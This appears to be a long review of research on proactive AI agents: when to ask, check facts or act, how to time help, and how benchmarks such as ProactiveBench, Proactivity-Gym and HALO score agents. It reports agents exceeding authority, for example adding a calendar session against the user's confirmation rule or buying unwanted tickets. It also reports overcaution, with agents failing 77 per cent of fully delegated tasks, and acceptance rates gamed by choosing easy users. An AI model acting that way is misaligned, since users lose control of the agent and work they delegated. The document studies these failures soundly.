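The two middle rows use the earlier estimates for a Lisbon holiday, with and without the information that the user has no leave left. That information changed the agent's best guess about the goal, but with these penalties, asking is the best choice in both cases.

Asking is useful over such a wide range of probabilities because this question takes so little time. If a question takes $q$ minutes, the agent should ask when the probability is between $q/B$ and $1-q/C$. This range shrinks as $q$ rises and disappears when $q$ reaches 2.4.

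LookOut used two thresholds in this way. In one mode, an animated character spoke to the user. When LookOut's confidence was high, the character announced that it had prepared a calendar view or a tentative appointment. When confidence was lower, it asked whether the user wanted one. If the user didn't answer, the character apologised and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer if the goal was more probable, or if the user said something like "hmmm".

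LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold implicitly weighs the harm of wrong help against the benefit of correct help. For example, someone who tells an agent to act only above 90 per cent is treating the harm as nine times the benefit.

Horvitz also advises doing less when the agent is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the relevant week and let the user take over. Smaller steps have different benefits and drawbacks from larger ones, so each needs its own threshold, even though the estimate of the user's goal is the same. A one-line fare alert, for example, might save one minute if the user is planning a holiday and waste half a minute if not, so it would be worth sending if the probability that they are planning one is above 33 per cent.

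### What overconfidence costs

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent confident in a set of cases but is right in only 60 per cent of them. It acts without asking, because 95 per cent is above the upper threshold, and expects to save 3.5 minutes each time. The actual average is

$$0.6\times 4-0.4\times 6=0.$$

Asking would have saved $0.6\times4-0.5=1.9$ minutes. Over twenty such decisions, the user misses out on 38 minutes of savings, even though the agent followed the rule every time.

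The opposite error, underconfidence, does much less harm here. An agent that is 60 per cent confident but right 95 per cent of the time asks when it should have acted, and gains 3.3 minutes instead of 3.5. Gumbo's confidence errors were of this kind, so it would lose little under these assumptions. Underconfidence does more harm when the agent can't ask. An agent that is 50 per cent confident but right 95 per cent of the time would then wait, and lose 3.5 minutes of help each time.

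Good calibration on average may not be enough either. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent confident in each of 100 cases. Ninety are price refunds, where it is always right, and ten are guesses about travel plans, where it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, but the user loses an average of one minute each time it acts on a travel guess, and would have gained 1.5 minutes if it had asked. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for cases of different difficulty.

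### What the rule leaves out

The rule takes the four utilities as inputs but gives no way of finding them, and they differ between people. Suppose correct help saves each of two users 4 minutes, but wrong help wastes 1 minute for the first and 16 for the second. The agent should then act for the first user if its help is more than 20 per cent likely to be correct, and for the second if it is more than 80 per cent likely. At 65 per cent, it should act only for the first. If it used the average loss of 8.5 minutes for both users, its threshold would be 68 per cent and it would act for neither. It is also hard to predict whether a more active agent will suit people better. *HALO* (2026) compared two pairs of models at the same moments, and the model that intervened more often was more acceptable in the first pair but less acceptable in the second.

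The rule treats each decision separately, but the harm from mistakes can also build up over time. A tenth wrong alert in a week may lead the user to switch the agent off and lose its correct help too.

Questions also interrupt the user. Half a minute is a reasonable estimate of the time a question takes when the user is between tasks, but one that breaks their concentration could easily set them back more than 2.4 minutes. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) studied this problem in *experience sampling*, a research method that asks people at intervals about their intentions, needs or feelings. They compared ways of choosing when to ask, and the more sophisticated ones weighed the expected value of the answer against the disruption. The answers helped build a predictive model of the user, so a question could be worth asking to improve later decisions as well as the current one.

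The form of an interruption may matter as much as its content. *Jarvis* (2026) tested two versions of a speech agent in group conversations, one that spoke directly and one that raised a hand and waited for permission. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" was 3.57 for the first version and 4.70 for the second. They always tried the hand-raising version second, though, so part of the increase may have come from getting used to the agent.

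People can be wrong about their own behaviour, so a question won't always reveal the goal, as the example also assumed it would. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) analysed a trial that sent people prompts about brushing their teeth, scheduled around the times they had said they brushed. People brushed in only 1,808 of the 3,319 periods with a prompt. When they brushed after the prompt, they did so an average of 2.2 hours later.

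If the user's answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the penalties are the same as before, the range in which asking is best shrinks from 12.5–92 per cent to about 26–84 per cent. Unreliable answers therefore make both waiting and acting more attractive. This adjustment doesn't cover the undecided user described by Kaur and colleagues, who has no goal to report.

If an agent buys a non-refundable ticket that nobody wanted, the harm is irreversible, and the loss might be worth 1,000 minutes of the user's time. If a question still takes half a minute, the threshold between asking and acting, $1-q/C$, becomes $1-0.5/1000=0.9995$, so the agent should buy without asking only if it is more than 99.95 per cent sure. It is very hard to show that an agent's confidence is accurate at that level. Even 6,000 correct purchases in a row would only just support the claim, at the usual 95 per cent level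 of statistical confidence. A fixed rule that the agent must get approval before buying anything is easier to justify than a threshold that nobody can check.

### Asking the person or checking the facts

An agent can sometimes look up what it doesn't know instead of asking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, studied this choice in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In one example, a customer wants a later flight. Only the customer knows what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number. One failed attempt stalled because the agent asked the customer for the ticket number. In another, the agent looked up the available flights without asking what "later" meant, and booked the wrong one.

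Li and colleagues classified 19,022 decisions from τ-bench by where the missing information could be found. A language model, GPT-5.5, suggested the labels and the researchers corrected them. In 89.1 per cent of cases, the answer was in the company's records, its policies, a calculation or the earlier conversation. The other 10.9 per cent depended on information that only the customer could supply. The researchers also found 645 cases in which an agent asked customers for information it could have looked up.

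These proportions probably don't apply to an agent that starts helping without a request. Li and colleagues call their agents proactive because the agents seek missing information on their own initiative, but the customers in τ-bench have already asked for something. The company's database also holds most of the relevant facts, whereas in the case of the three evenings of Lisbon searches, much more of the missing information is known only to the user.

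Their method for choosing a source of information could still be useful. At each step, a model proposes five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates how likely each possible next action is under each interpretation. If different interpretations lead to different actions, the agent should ask the user. If the right action is unclear even for a given goal, the agent should check the facts.

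The calculation uses *entropy*, $H$, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all the actions are equally probable. If $p_k$ is the distribution of actions under interpretation $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $K$ interpretations, then

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)}_{\text{uncertainty about the goal}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)}_{\text{uncertainty about the facts}}.$$

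In a simple case, the Lisbon searches have just two interpretations, a holiday or an errand. If a holiday clearly calls for a fare alert and an errand clearly calls for a single price, each interpretation has an entropy of zero, but their average is split evenly between the two actions and has an entropy of 0.69. All of the uncertainty is about the goal, so the agent should ask. If the agent is instead split evenly between the same two airports under both interpretations, the total is again 0.69, but all of the uncertainty is about the facts, so the agent should look up which airport the user normally flies from.

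The system asks the user if its uncertainty about the goal is above 0.25. Otherwise, it checks the facts if its uncertainty about them is above 0.20, and acts if neither limit is exceeded. It considers the goal first because the goal determines which facts matter. Li and colleagues chose the limits using 240 labelled decisions. They also trained a small model to write the questions, rewarding it when the user's answer made their real goal or the correct next action easier to predict.

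They tested the system on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with simulated users:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| Asking only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Checking only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Language model told to choose | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Full system | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Completion rates were low partly because the agent was a small model. When the researchers replaced it with a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, completion rose from 37.1 per cent for the agent alone to 48.2 per cent with their system. The version that only checked scored 30.0 per cent on airline tasks, against 29.3 for the full system, but did slightly worse than the agent alone on shop tasks. These results support choosing between the two sources, although the full system differed from some of the simpler versions by only a few tasks.

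More checking did not always help. The system completed the most tasks, 29.4 per cent, when it was limited to 16 estimates of uncertainty per task, each of which takes 30 calls to a model. Without a limit, it completed 28.2 per cent and took about a quarter longer. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated questions and checks had filled the record with redundant or barely relevant evidence.

The limits also depend on the model. GLM-4-32B had a completion rate of 33.3 per cent with limits set for the original model and 37.0 per cent with limits set for GLM-4-32B. A developer who upgrades a proactive agent's model may therefore need to reset the point at which the agent asks for help.

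The method leaves out the utilities in Horvitz's rule, so its limit of 0.25 is the same whether the next action is to read a web page or to cancel a booking. An agent could combine the two approaches by using the entropy calculation to decide whether to consult the user or the records, and the utilities to decide whether the answer is worth having.

### Choosing the moment

Horvitz found that LookOut's users needed time with a message before they were ready for help. He measured how long people took between opening an email and asking for the calendar, and this time increased with the length of the message, up to a point. LookOut used this relationship to decide how long to delay its offers, and could also learn an individual user's timing.

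Whether help is worthwhile can depend on its timing. If a fare alert takes up 6 minutes of the user's time during a presentation but only one minute afterwards, the threshold falls from 60 to 20 per cent. An agent that puts the probability at 50 per cent should then hold the alert until the presentation ends, provided the fare is likely to last. *Designing for the Moment* (2026) summarises evidence that interruptions feel less disruptive at *breakpoints*, the natural pauses between pieces of work. It also cites field studies in which people often read alerts to stay informed and put off acting on them, which is another reason not to treat an ignored alert as a sign that the agent inferred the wrong goal.

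Researchers still haven't settled how to measure the burden of an interruption. In the survey *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An finds two bodies of research that rarely cite each other. Researchers working between 1999 and 2017 modelled the burden carefully but had no capable assistants. Recent studies use capable assistants, but each considers only part of the burden, such as false alarms, mental effort or computing. *Time and Space* (2026), for example, proposes an agent that sends a reminder if a deadline is near, the matter is still open and the value of acting outweighs the burden of interrupting, but the paper leaves both the value and the burden for others to specify.

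An points to mobile health as a field that has made more progress. A health app can randomly decide at each opportunity whether to send a prompt, as the toothbrushing trial did, and then compare what people do with and without one. This works because researchers have agreed on an outcome to measure. Developers of a general assistant have no agreed measure of success to train it on.

Researchers are getting better at describing good timing. Many tests count help as well timed if it comes within a fixed period around one correct moment. *FLUID* (2026) instead uses a period that opens when the user finishes speaking or first shows signs of a need, and closes when the help stops being useful. Help can score higher at some points in that period than at others. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) varies only the timing of a contribution to a group chat, keeping the contribution itself the same, and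 compares that timing with the participants' own preferences.

Timing is difficult even when the agent knows the goal. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could recognise when a person was ready for the next instruction. They used recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as making a badge or mixing a drink, with instructions from a mixed-reality headset. The people in the recordings had to tell the system when they were ready. The researchers checked the models' judgments on 1,179 sub-steps against their own annotations of when the objects were in the correct state.

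Some models received new information every second and had to decide whether the person had finished. In another version, the model estimated how long the sub-step would take, looked again after that time and made a new estimate if necessary. A simple baseline assumed that everyone would take as long as an expert, or ten seconds longer:

| Method | Sub-steps with a premature instruction | Share of possible time saved |
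|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Expert's time plus 10 seconds | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4, a picture every second | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video every second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, estimating when to look again | 11.0% | 31.9% |

The video version had the best accuracy of all the methods when the researchers scored each answer separately, but it would have moved on too early in nearly half of the sub-steps. If perfect timing would save ten seconds per sub-step, the video version saves about 1.3 seconds more per sub-step than the version that estimates when to look again, but it also gives about 37 more premature instructions per 100 sub-steps. It is therefore better only if each premature instruction wastes less than about four seconds. That seems unlikely, because a premature instruction can confuse someone or spoil the task.

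No one received these instructions, because the researchers only analysed existing recordings. They also left out slower reasoning models. Andrist and colleagues argue that a live study would be premature, because frequent mistakes would frustrate people and make it hard to judge the effect of good timing. They suggest that an agent could ask "are you ready?" or wait until several cues agree, such as a finished object, a pause in speech and a plausible elapsed time.

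### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, distinguishes immediate desires from final goals. Immediate desires are the outcomes a person is asking for, and final goals are the deeper objectives behind the request. Anthropic wants Claude to pay attention to both, and to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. When there is no request, a proactive agent has to infer the immediate desire as well as the final goal.

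The constitution's reasoning about when to ask resembles Horvitz's. It says that stopping for human input during a long task can waste a lot of time, and encourages Claude to keep working where it can, for instance by making choices that are easy to reverse. It also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need to understand what people intend in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" describes how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people intend and prefer.

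The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Stating an assumption is a useful middle course between asking and acting silently, because the user can correct it but doesn't have to answer before the agent continues.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. A proactive agent might face a hard case when a user once mentioned wanting to see Lisbon, has looked at fares on three evenings and has a colleague going there in May.

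## Testing whether an agent has understood the user

To score an agent on a case like this, a tester has to know the user's goal, but no record contains it. Every test of a proactive agent therefore uses a substitute for that goal. A high score shows that the agent matches the substitute, but the agent may still not understand the user.

### Substitutes for the true goal

Testers have mostly relied on five sources:

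| Source of the answer | What it measures | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own report | What the user says they wanted | The user may misremember, or may not have decided |
| The user's next request | What the user asked for, and when | It misses help the user would have liked but didn't request |
| Acceptance of a suggestion | Whether the user took up the offer | People accept and refuse for reasons unrelated to the goal |
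| An outside annotator | What the record suggests to another person | The annotator sees no more than the agent does |
| A simulated user | Whether the agent found a goal that the tester wrote | The simulation may reveal the goal more readily than a person would |

The user's own report comes closest, because it can include the colleague's request or the refused leave. But it depends on memory, and someone explaining on Friday what they were doing on Monday may choose an explanation that fits how the week turned out.

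The next request avoids this problem and supplies an exact time. In ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues used it as the sign of a need.

Acceptance is the easiest measure to collect, since any product can log it. Suppose an agent sends fare alerts to 100 users, believing that each is planning a holiday, and is right about 60 of them. Half of those 60 open the alert, and the other half swipe it away because they are busy. Of the 40 whom the agent misread, 20 also open it, some to get a price for a colleague and some out of curiosity. The agent was right about 30 of the 50 users who accepted the alert and 30 of the 50 who refused it, so acceptance gives no information about whether it was right. Acceptance is probably more informative in practice, but Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Proactive Service Agents* that an agent can also raise its acceptance rate by choosing easy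 users or persuasive defaults.

Outside annotators have to interpret what the user is doing, just as the agent does, and can misread it in the same way. Research on emotions gives some evidence of how far their readings can differ from the user's own, because testers can compare annotators with the people who wrote the messages. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which used customer-service chats, agreement between annotators and writers averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that annotators did very well on posts that expressed an emotion explicitly, and worse on posts without clear linguistic cues. Goals may be easier to read than emotions, but a log of fare searches contains no explicit statement of either. Three annotators who all conclude "planning a holiday" may agree only because they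 have read the same incomplete log.

### ProactiveBench and scoring by acceptance

An early test for agents built on language models, ProactiveBench, shows what can happen when testers combine several of these substitutes. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, gave agents a stream of events from coding, writing and daily life. At each event, the agent could propose a task or stay silent, and its objective was to maximise acceptance:

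$$R_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it proposes a task and the user accepts,}\\ 1 & \text{if it stays silent and the user needs no help,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Three annotators, rather than the people whose activity the researchers recorded, judged whether a user would accept each proposed task, and no one established what the user was trying to do. The annotators looked at the events and several proposals, then marked each proposal "accept" or "reject", or rejected them all if the events suggested no task. The majority decided. Lu and colleagues then trained a language model on 1,640 of these labelled examples to imitate the annotators, and used this *reward model* to score the agents. A score on ProactiveBench is therefore one model's estimate of what annotators would think a user would accept.

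The reward model matched the annotators' verdict in about 92 per cent of 120 test cases. Untrained models did much worse. Judging by the published percentages, GPT-4o approved of the agent's behaviour in 119 of the 120 cases, including every case in which the agent had offered unneeded help.

The best agent had an F1 score of 66.47 per cent, with a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 49.78 per cent. A program that always offers help would score 67 per cent if users accepted half of its offers. The agent's other figures imply that it stayed silent at only about four of the 233 test events. Training had improved its proposals, raising its precision from 44 per cent, but the agent had hardly learned when not to offer help.

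Lu and colleagues also let agents make up to three proposals at once, and counted a success if the reward model accepted any of them. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 64.6 to 77.7 per cent. An agent watching the Lisbon searches could do well under this rule by offering hotel deals, a single price to forward and a travel documentary. Offering several options may be useful to the person, but if they choose one, that doesn't show that the agent knew which one they wanted.

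### Simulated users and fixed answers

A simulated user is usually a language model playing a person whose goal the tester has written down, so the tester knows the right answer and can run the same situation hundreds of times. But the model produces the cues the agent uses to infer the goal, and these may differ from the cues a person would give.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench customer-service tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The simulators were too helpful, often giving a name, an email address, an order number and a date in the first message, where a person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return". Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were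 short, compared with 29 per cent of people's.

These customers had all asked for something, so the percentages don't carry over to proactive agents. The bias may well be worse for proactive agents, though, because they have to infer what the user hasn't said, and a simulator that volunteers information leaves them less to infer.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones, so testers can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed number of points. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some features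 of its behavior improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Tests of the simulators can also miss bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examined four sets of such tests. None of them detected a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, even though the bias changed the agents' scores and ranks.

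Testers don't have to rely on anyone's opinion if the right help produces a result they can check. In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) had agents read a user's chats and keep a timetable up to date, then compared the result with the correct timetable. They wrote the schedule first and generated the chats from it, so they knew the right answer. GPT-5.1 produced a completely correct timetable in only 26.7 per cent of cases. They also counted unneeded interventions and missed needs separately. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable at more than 93 per cent of the moments when it should have left it alone, but missed only 22 per cent of the moments when it should have acted.

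Comparing an agent's inference with a fixed answer works for a hike that two friends have agreed on, but not for why someone spent three evenings searching. Even when there is a fixed answer, it can be too narrow. In τ-bench, an automatic check compares the shop's or airline's database with the expected result. The people playing the customers judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

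### Why test scores shrink in daily use

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of a user's needs and also fires at 50 per cent of all other moments. If $\pi$ is the share of moments at which the user needs help, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The detector's precision depends heavily on $\pi$, which is called the *base rate*:

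| Share of moments that are needs | Correct interventions per 1,000 moments | False interventions per 1,000 moments | Precision | F1 score | F1 score of always helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 400 | 250 | 62% | 70% | 67% |
| One quarter | 200 | 375 | 35% | 48% | 40% |
| One in twenty | 40 | 475 | 8% | 14% | 10% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. A developer who tests it on a balanced set will find that most of its interventions were right, even though eleven out of twelve will be wrong for a user who needs help at one moment in twenty.

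Tests tend to have high base rates of need because their designers want to study needs. In some, every moment involves a need. In PROBE, for example, one of the tests in the survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues, every case contains a problem for the agent to find, so a model can't lose marks for failing to stay silent.

Accuracy is misleading in the opposite direction. At a base rate of one in twenty, a program that never helps is right 95 per cent of the time, while the detector in the table is right 52 per cent of the time. Tang, Cao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the base rate first and adding the number of false interventions per hour. If the detector makes a decision once a minute, the last row of the table corresponds to more than 28 false interventions an hour. For even half of its interventions to be correct, it could intervene at only about 4 per cent of the moments when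 the user needs nothing.

Counting moments can also make an agent look better than it is, because one need may last for several minutes and several alerts during it can each count as correct. Tang, Cao and colleagues propose matching each need with at most one intervention, made while help is still useful. Suppose a user has two needs, and an agent sends three alerts during the first, none during the second and two when nothing is wrong. Repeated alerts count as errors, so only one of the five is correct and precision is 20 per cent. The agent responded to one of the two needs, so recall is 50 per cent.

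Outside a test, the base rate changes, and the agent's alerts can also change what the user does. In a recording, the user does the same thing whatever the agent predicts, but a real alert may help them, distract them or give them a new idea. An agent can predict very well when someone is about to fail and still do harm, because its interventions may also disrupt people who would have succeeded. Of the 13 tests and studies that Tang, Cao and colleagues compare in detail, 11 recorded no outcomes for people, and none followed individuals over the long term.

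### Proactivity-Gym

A test can include the consequences of an intervention by simulating several days in a row. Proactivity-Gym, which Oh and colleagues released in September 2026 with the framework and experiments described earlier, has ten scenarios in areas such as travel, shopping, research and health, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. The agent can read messages, calendars and files, and its actions affect what happens later.

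In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should discover that Jordan also needs a £10 cable to connect it to a laptop. The next morning, Jordan has a 20-minute phone session, which can't fit both a 10-minute review of the purchase and a 20-minute discussion of the warranty. Orders close at noon but the warranty can wait, so the agent should raise only the purchase. Whether it may place the order itself depends on which of three personas Jordan has. The first wants to approve everything, the second allows the agent to save a plan, and the third has also authorised the £160 purchase.

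The test gives separate scores for these three parts:

- The task capability score covers whether the agent found the need and did useful work.
- The timing score gives credit only if the agent attends to the urgent task and explicitly defers the other.
- The depth score is the share of tasks in which the agent went as far as the user wanted and no further.

A language model also plays Jordan, but fixed rules decide whether Jordan approves a request, and the model only puts the decision into words. This prevents an agent from getting permission just because the model is too agreeable.

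The 23 combinations of model and harness covered nine models. Each combination went through every scenario with every persona three times, or 90 runs in all. These are some of the results:

| Model and harness | Task capability (0–100) | Timing | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% |
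| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 19.4% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, OpenClaw | 45.5 | 3.9% | 46.4% |

Changing only the harness raised Claude Opus 5's timing score by 21 points but lowered its depth score by 4. A single combined score would not have shown that the two moved in opposite directions.

The low timing scores understate the agents' performance, because an agent that chose the urgent task but didn't mention the warranty got no credit. Averaged over all the combinations, agents attended to the urgent task in 44 per cent of runs but explicitly deferred the other one in only 11 per cent.

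The depth scores vary much less, and more capable models scored only slightly better. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a fixed rule, such as always making a suggestion, would have scored. Many of the errors came from caution. In 77 per cent of cases where the user had delegated a task completely, agents made no valid attempt to carry it out.

The main runs used models with reasoning turned off. Setting it to the highest level raised GPT-5.6 Sol's task capability in Codex from 50 to 59, but its depth score barely changed. Newer models would probably do better on the tasks, but it is less clear that they would be better at judging how far to go.

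### How one misaligned action affected trust

Oh and colleagues also used their 30-person study to find out whether people care about intervention depth when the agent's work is good. The participants, a mix of students and professionals, saw the logs of four simulated weeks. They imagined being the user and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work was correct throughout, and only its intervention depth changed.

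In one log, a user who is learning a language tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a sensible session in a free slot without asking and reports it afterwards.

Average trust fell by 1.86 points when the agent went from an action that matched the user's instructions to one that didn't, but rose by only 1.27 points when it went the other way. When the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness.

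Too much caution also reduced trust. "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice," one participant wrote about an agent that had permission to go ahead. But participants treated too little caution as the more serious error. When they had to choose between incomplete work at the right depth and complete work at the wrong depth, 68 per cent chose the incomplete work if the user had required approval. Only 15 per cent did so if the user had delegated the task.

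This is good evidence that correct work doesn't excuse an agent that goes too far, but the exact numbers need careful interpretation. The user in these logs had stated the rule, sometimes twice, so the agent was ignoring an instruction. People might be more forgiving of an agent that wrongly guessed a preference the user hadn't stated. The survey also reminded participants of their earlier rating, which may have encouraged them to give a different one. Participants saw only one good action after the bad one, so the study can't show whether trust would have recovered in a month.

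### What AI judges miss

Proactivity-Gym also had two language models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, rate how far a user would trust each agent. Across the runs, their ratings correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, although it chose the right depth in only about half of its tasks. An agent could therefore get high trust ratings from these models while repeatedly doing what made the human participants lose trust.

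The comparison is indirect because the judges and the participants rated different logs. The work in the participants' logs was always correct, so depth was the main thing left to notice. The quality of the work in the judges' logs varied widely and may have affected their ratings more than depth did. A direct test would give both groups the same logs.

Other studies have also found AI judges too favorable, however. GPT-4o approved nearly everything in ProactiveBench. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate customer-service conversations that the participants had also rated. It rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did and overestimated their willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. AI judges seem better at checking a result than at estimating how the interaction felt to the user.

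Adding a second judge doesn't solve this. After averaging over runs, the two judges in Proactivity-Gym had a correlation of 0.98 on trust, so they ranked the agents almost identically while both giving little weight to depth. Raw agreement can also be misleading. The two judges gave the same timing verdict in 89.7 per cent of runs, but they both said "no" so often that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 82 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

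$$\kappa=\frac{0.897-0.816}{1-0.816}\approx 0.44.$$

The judges were therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

### A practical order of checks

A developer can start with the easiest check, which is to compare the agent with programs that ignore the user: one that always helps, one that never does, one that intervenes at random as often as the agent, and one that always offers the most common kind of help at a fixed depth. An agent that can't clearly beat all of them has not shown that it understands the user. This check would have exposed the weakness of the best ProactiveBench agent in an afternoon.

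The next step is to recalculate precision for several plausible base rates, as in the table above, which requires only the recall and the false-alarm rate. Those rates may change in daily use, so it is worth running the agent silently on some complete days of recordings and counting its false interventions per hour.

Testing with people is worth their time only after that. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the agents rank the same. For a proactive agent, the people should include some whose own data the agent is using, since nobody else can say what they wanted. The developer should ask them about moments when the agent stayed silent as well as about its suggestions, because a log of accepted and rejected offers doesn't show the needs the agent missed. Where omitting help is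 harmless, the agent can also withhold it at random, as health apps do with their prompts, so that the developer can see whether people are better off with the help than without it.

In every test, the developer should score the inferred goal, the timing and the depth of the help separately. *HALO* also notes that an agent can detect a real need and still respond too early or do too much. Proactivity-Gym's task capability score combines the goal with the execution. To separate them, the agent could write down the goal it has inferred before it acts, and the user could score that statement on its own. Tang, Cao and colleagues recommend testing the quality of the help twice, once at moments the tester knows to be right and once at moments the agent chooses, so that poor timing isn't mistaken for poor help.

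Suppose an agent gets the goal right in 90 per cent of its interventions, the moment in 60 per cent and the depth in 50 per cent. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right in only 27 per cent of interventions, although the three scores average 67 per cent. The separate scores also show that better inference about goals alone could raise the 27 per cent to 30 per cent at most.

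## The kinds of misreading that tests have found

A failed test case doesn't tell a developer what to repair. Several tests from 2026 therefore examine how each piece of help went wrong, and the errors they describe fall into six kinds. With the Lisbon searches, these might be:

| Error | Example | What the agent got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented need | It sends hotel offers to someone passing the time | The goal |
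| Acting too early | It offers to book before the user's leave has come through | The moment |
| Exceeding authority | It buys a ticket for a user who allows it only to make suggestions | The limits on what it may do |
| Missed need | It doesn't mention that the user's passport expires before the trip | The goal, or whether help was worth offering |
| Ignored preference | It suggests a 6 a.m. flight to someone who has told it they hate early starts | A condition the user attached to the goal |
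| Misapplied refusal | After the user refuses a hotel offer, it offers another hotel, or stops sending fare alerts as well | What the user was refusing |

Of these errors, only inventing a need always involves misreading the user's goal. An agent can make the others even when it infers the goal correctly, so better inference would not necessarily prevent them.

### How HALO diagnosed 8,000 responses

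*HALO*, published in October 2026, has the largest collection of such diagnoses. Each of its 400 scenarios follows a fictional person through four to six events, such as emails, calendar changes and payments. The agent sees the events up to a certain point. It can then search the person's apps, a database and text files without a time limit before taking one action or none. At least one fact that matters for the decision is only in the database or the files. For example, a calendar may show an upcoming trip, while the database lists missing supplies and a file states who may buy them. Together, these facts might justify a reminder but not a purchase.

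Ten models each produced 800 responses, and 20 annotators judged them. The annotators could accept silence as well as help. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded separately whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

| Model | Stayed silent | Premature | Excessive | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
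| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.9% | 23.9% | 18.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

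The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, of which 2,188 (61.20 per cent) were premature, excessive or both. Judging by the published rates, only 218 (about 6 per cent) were rejected because the model stayed silent when the person needed help. Even the best model gave acceptable responses only 72.88 per cent of the time.

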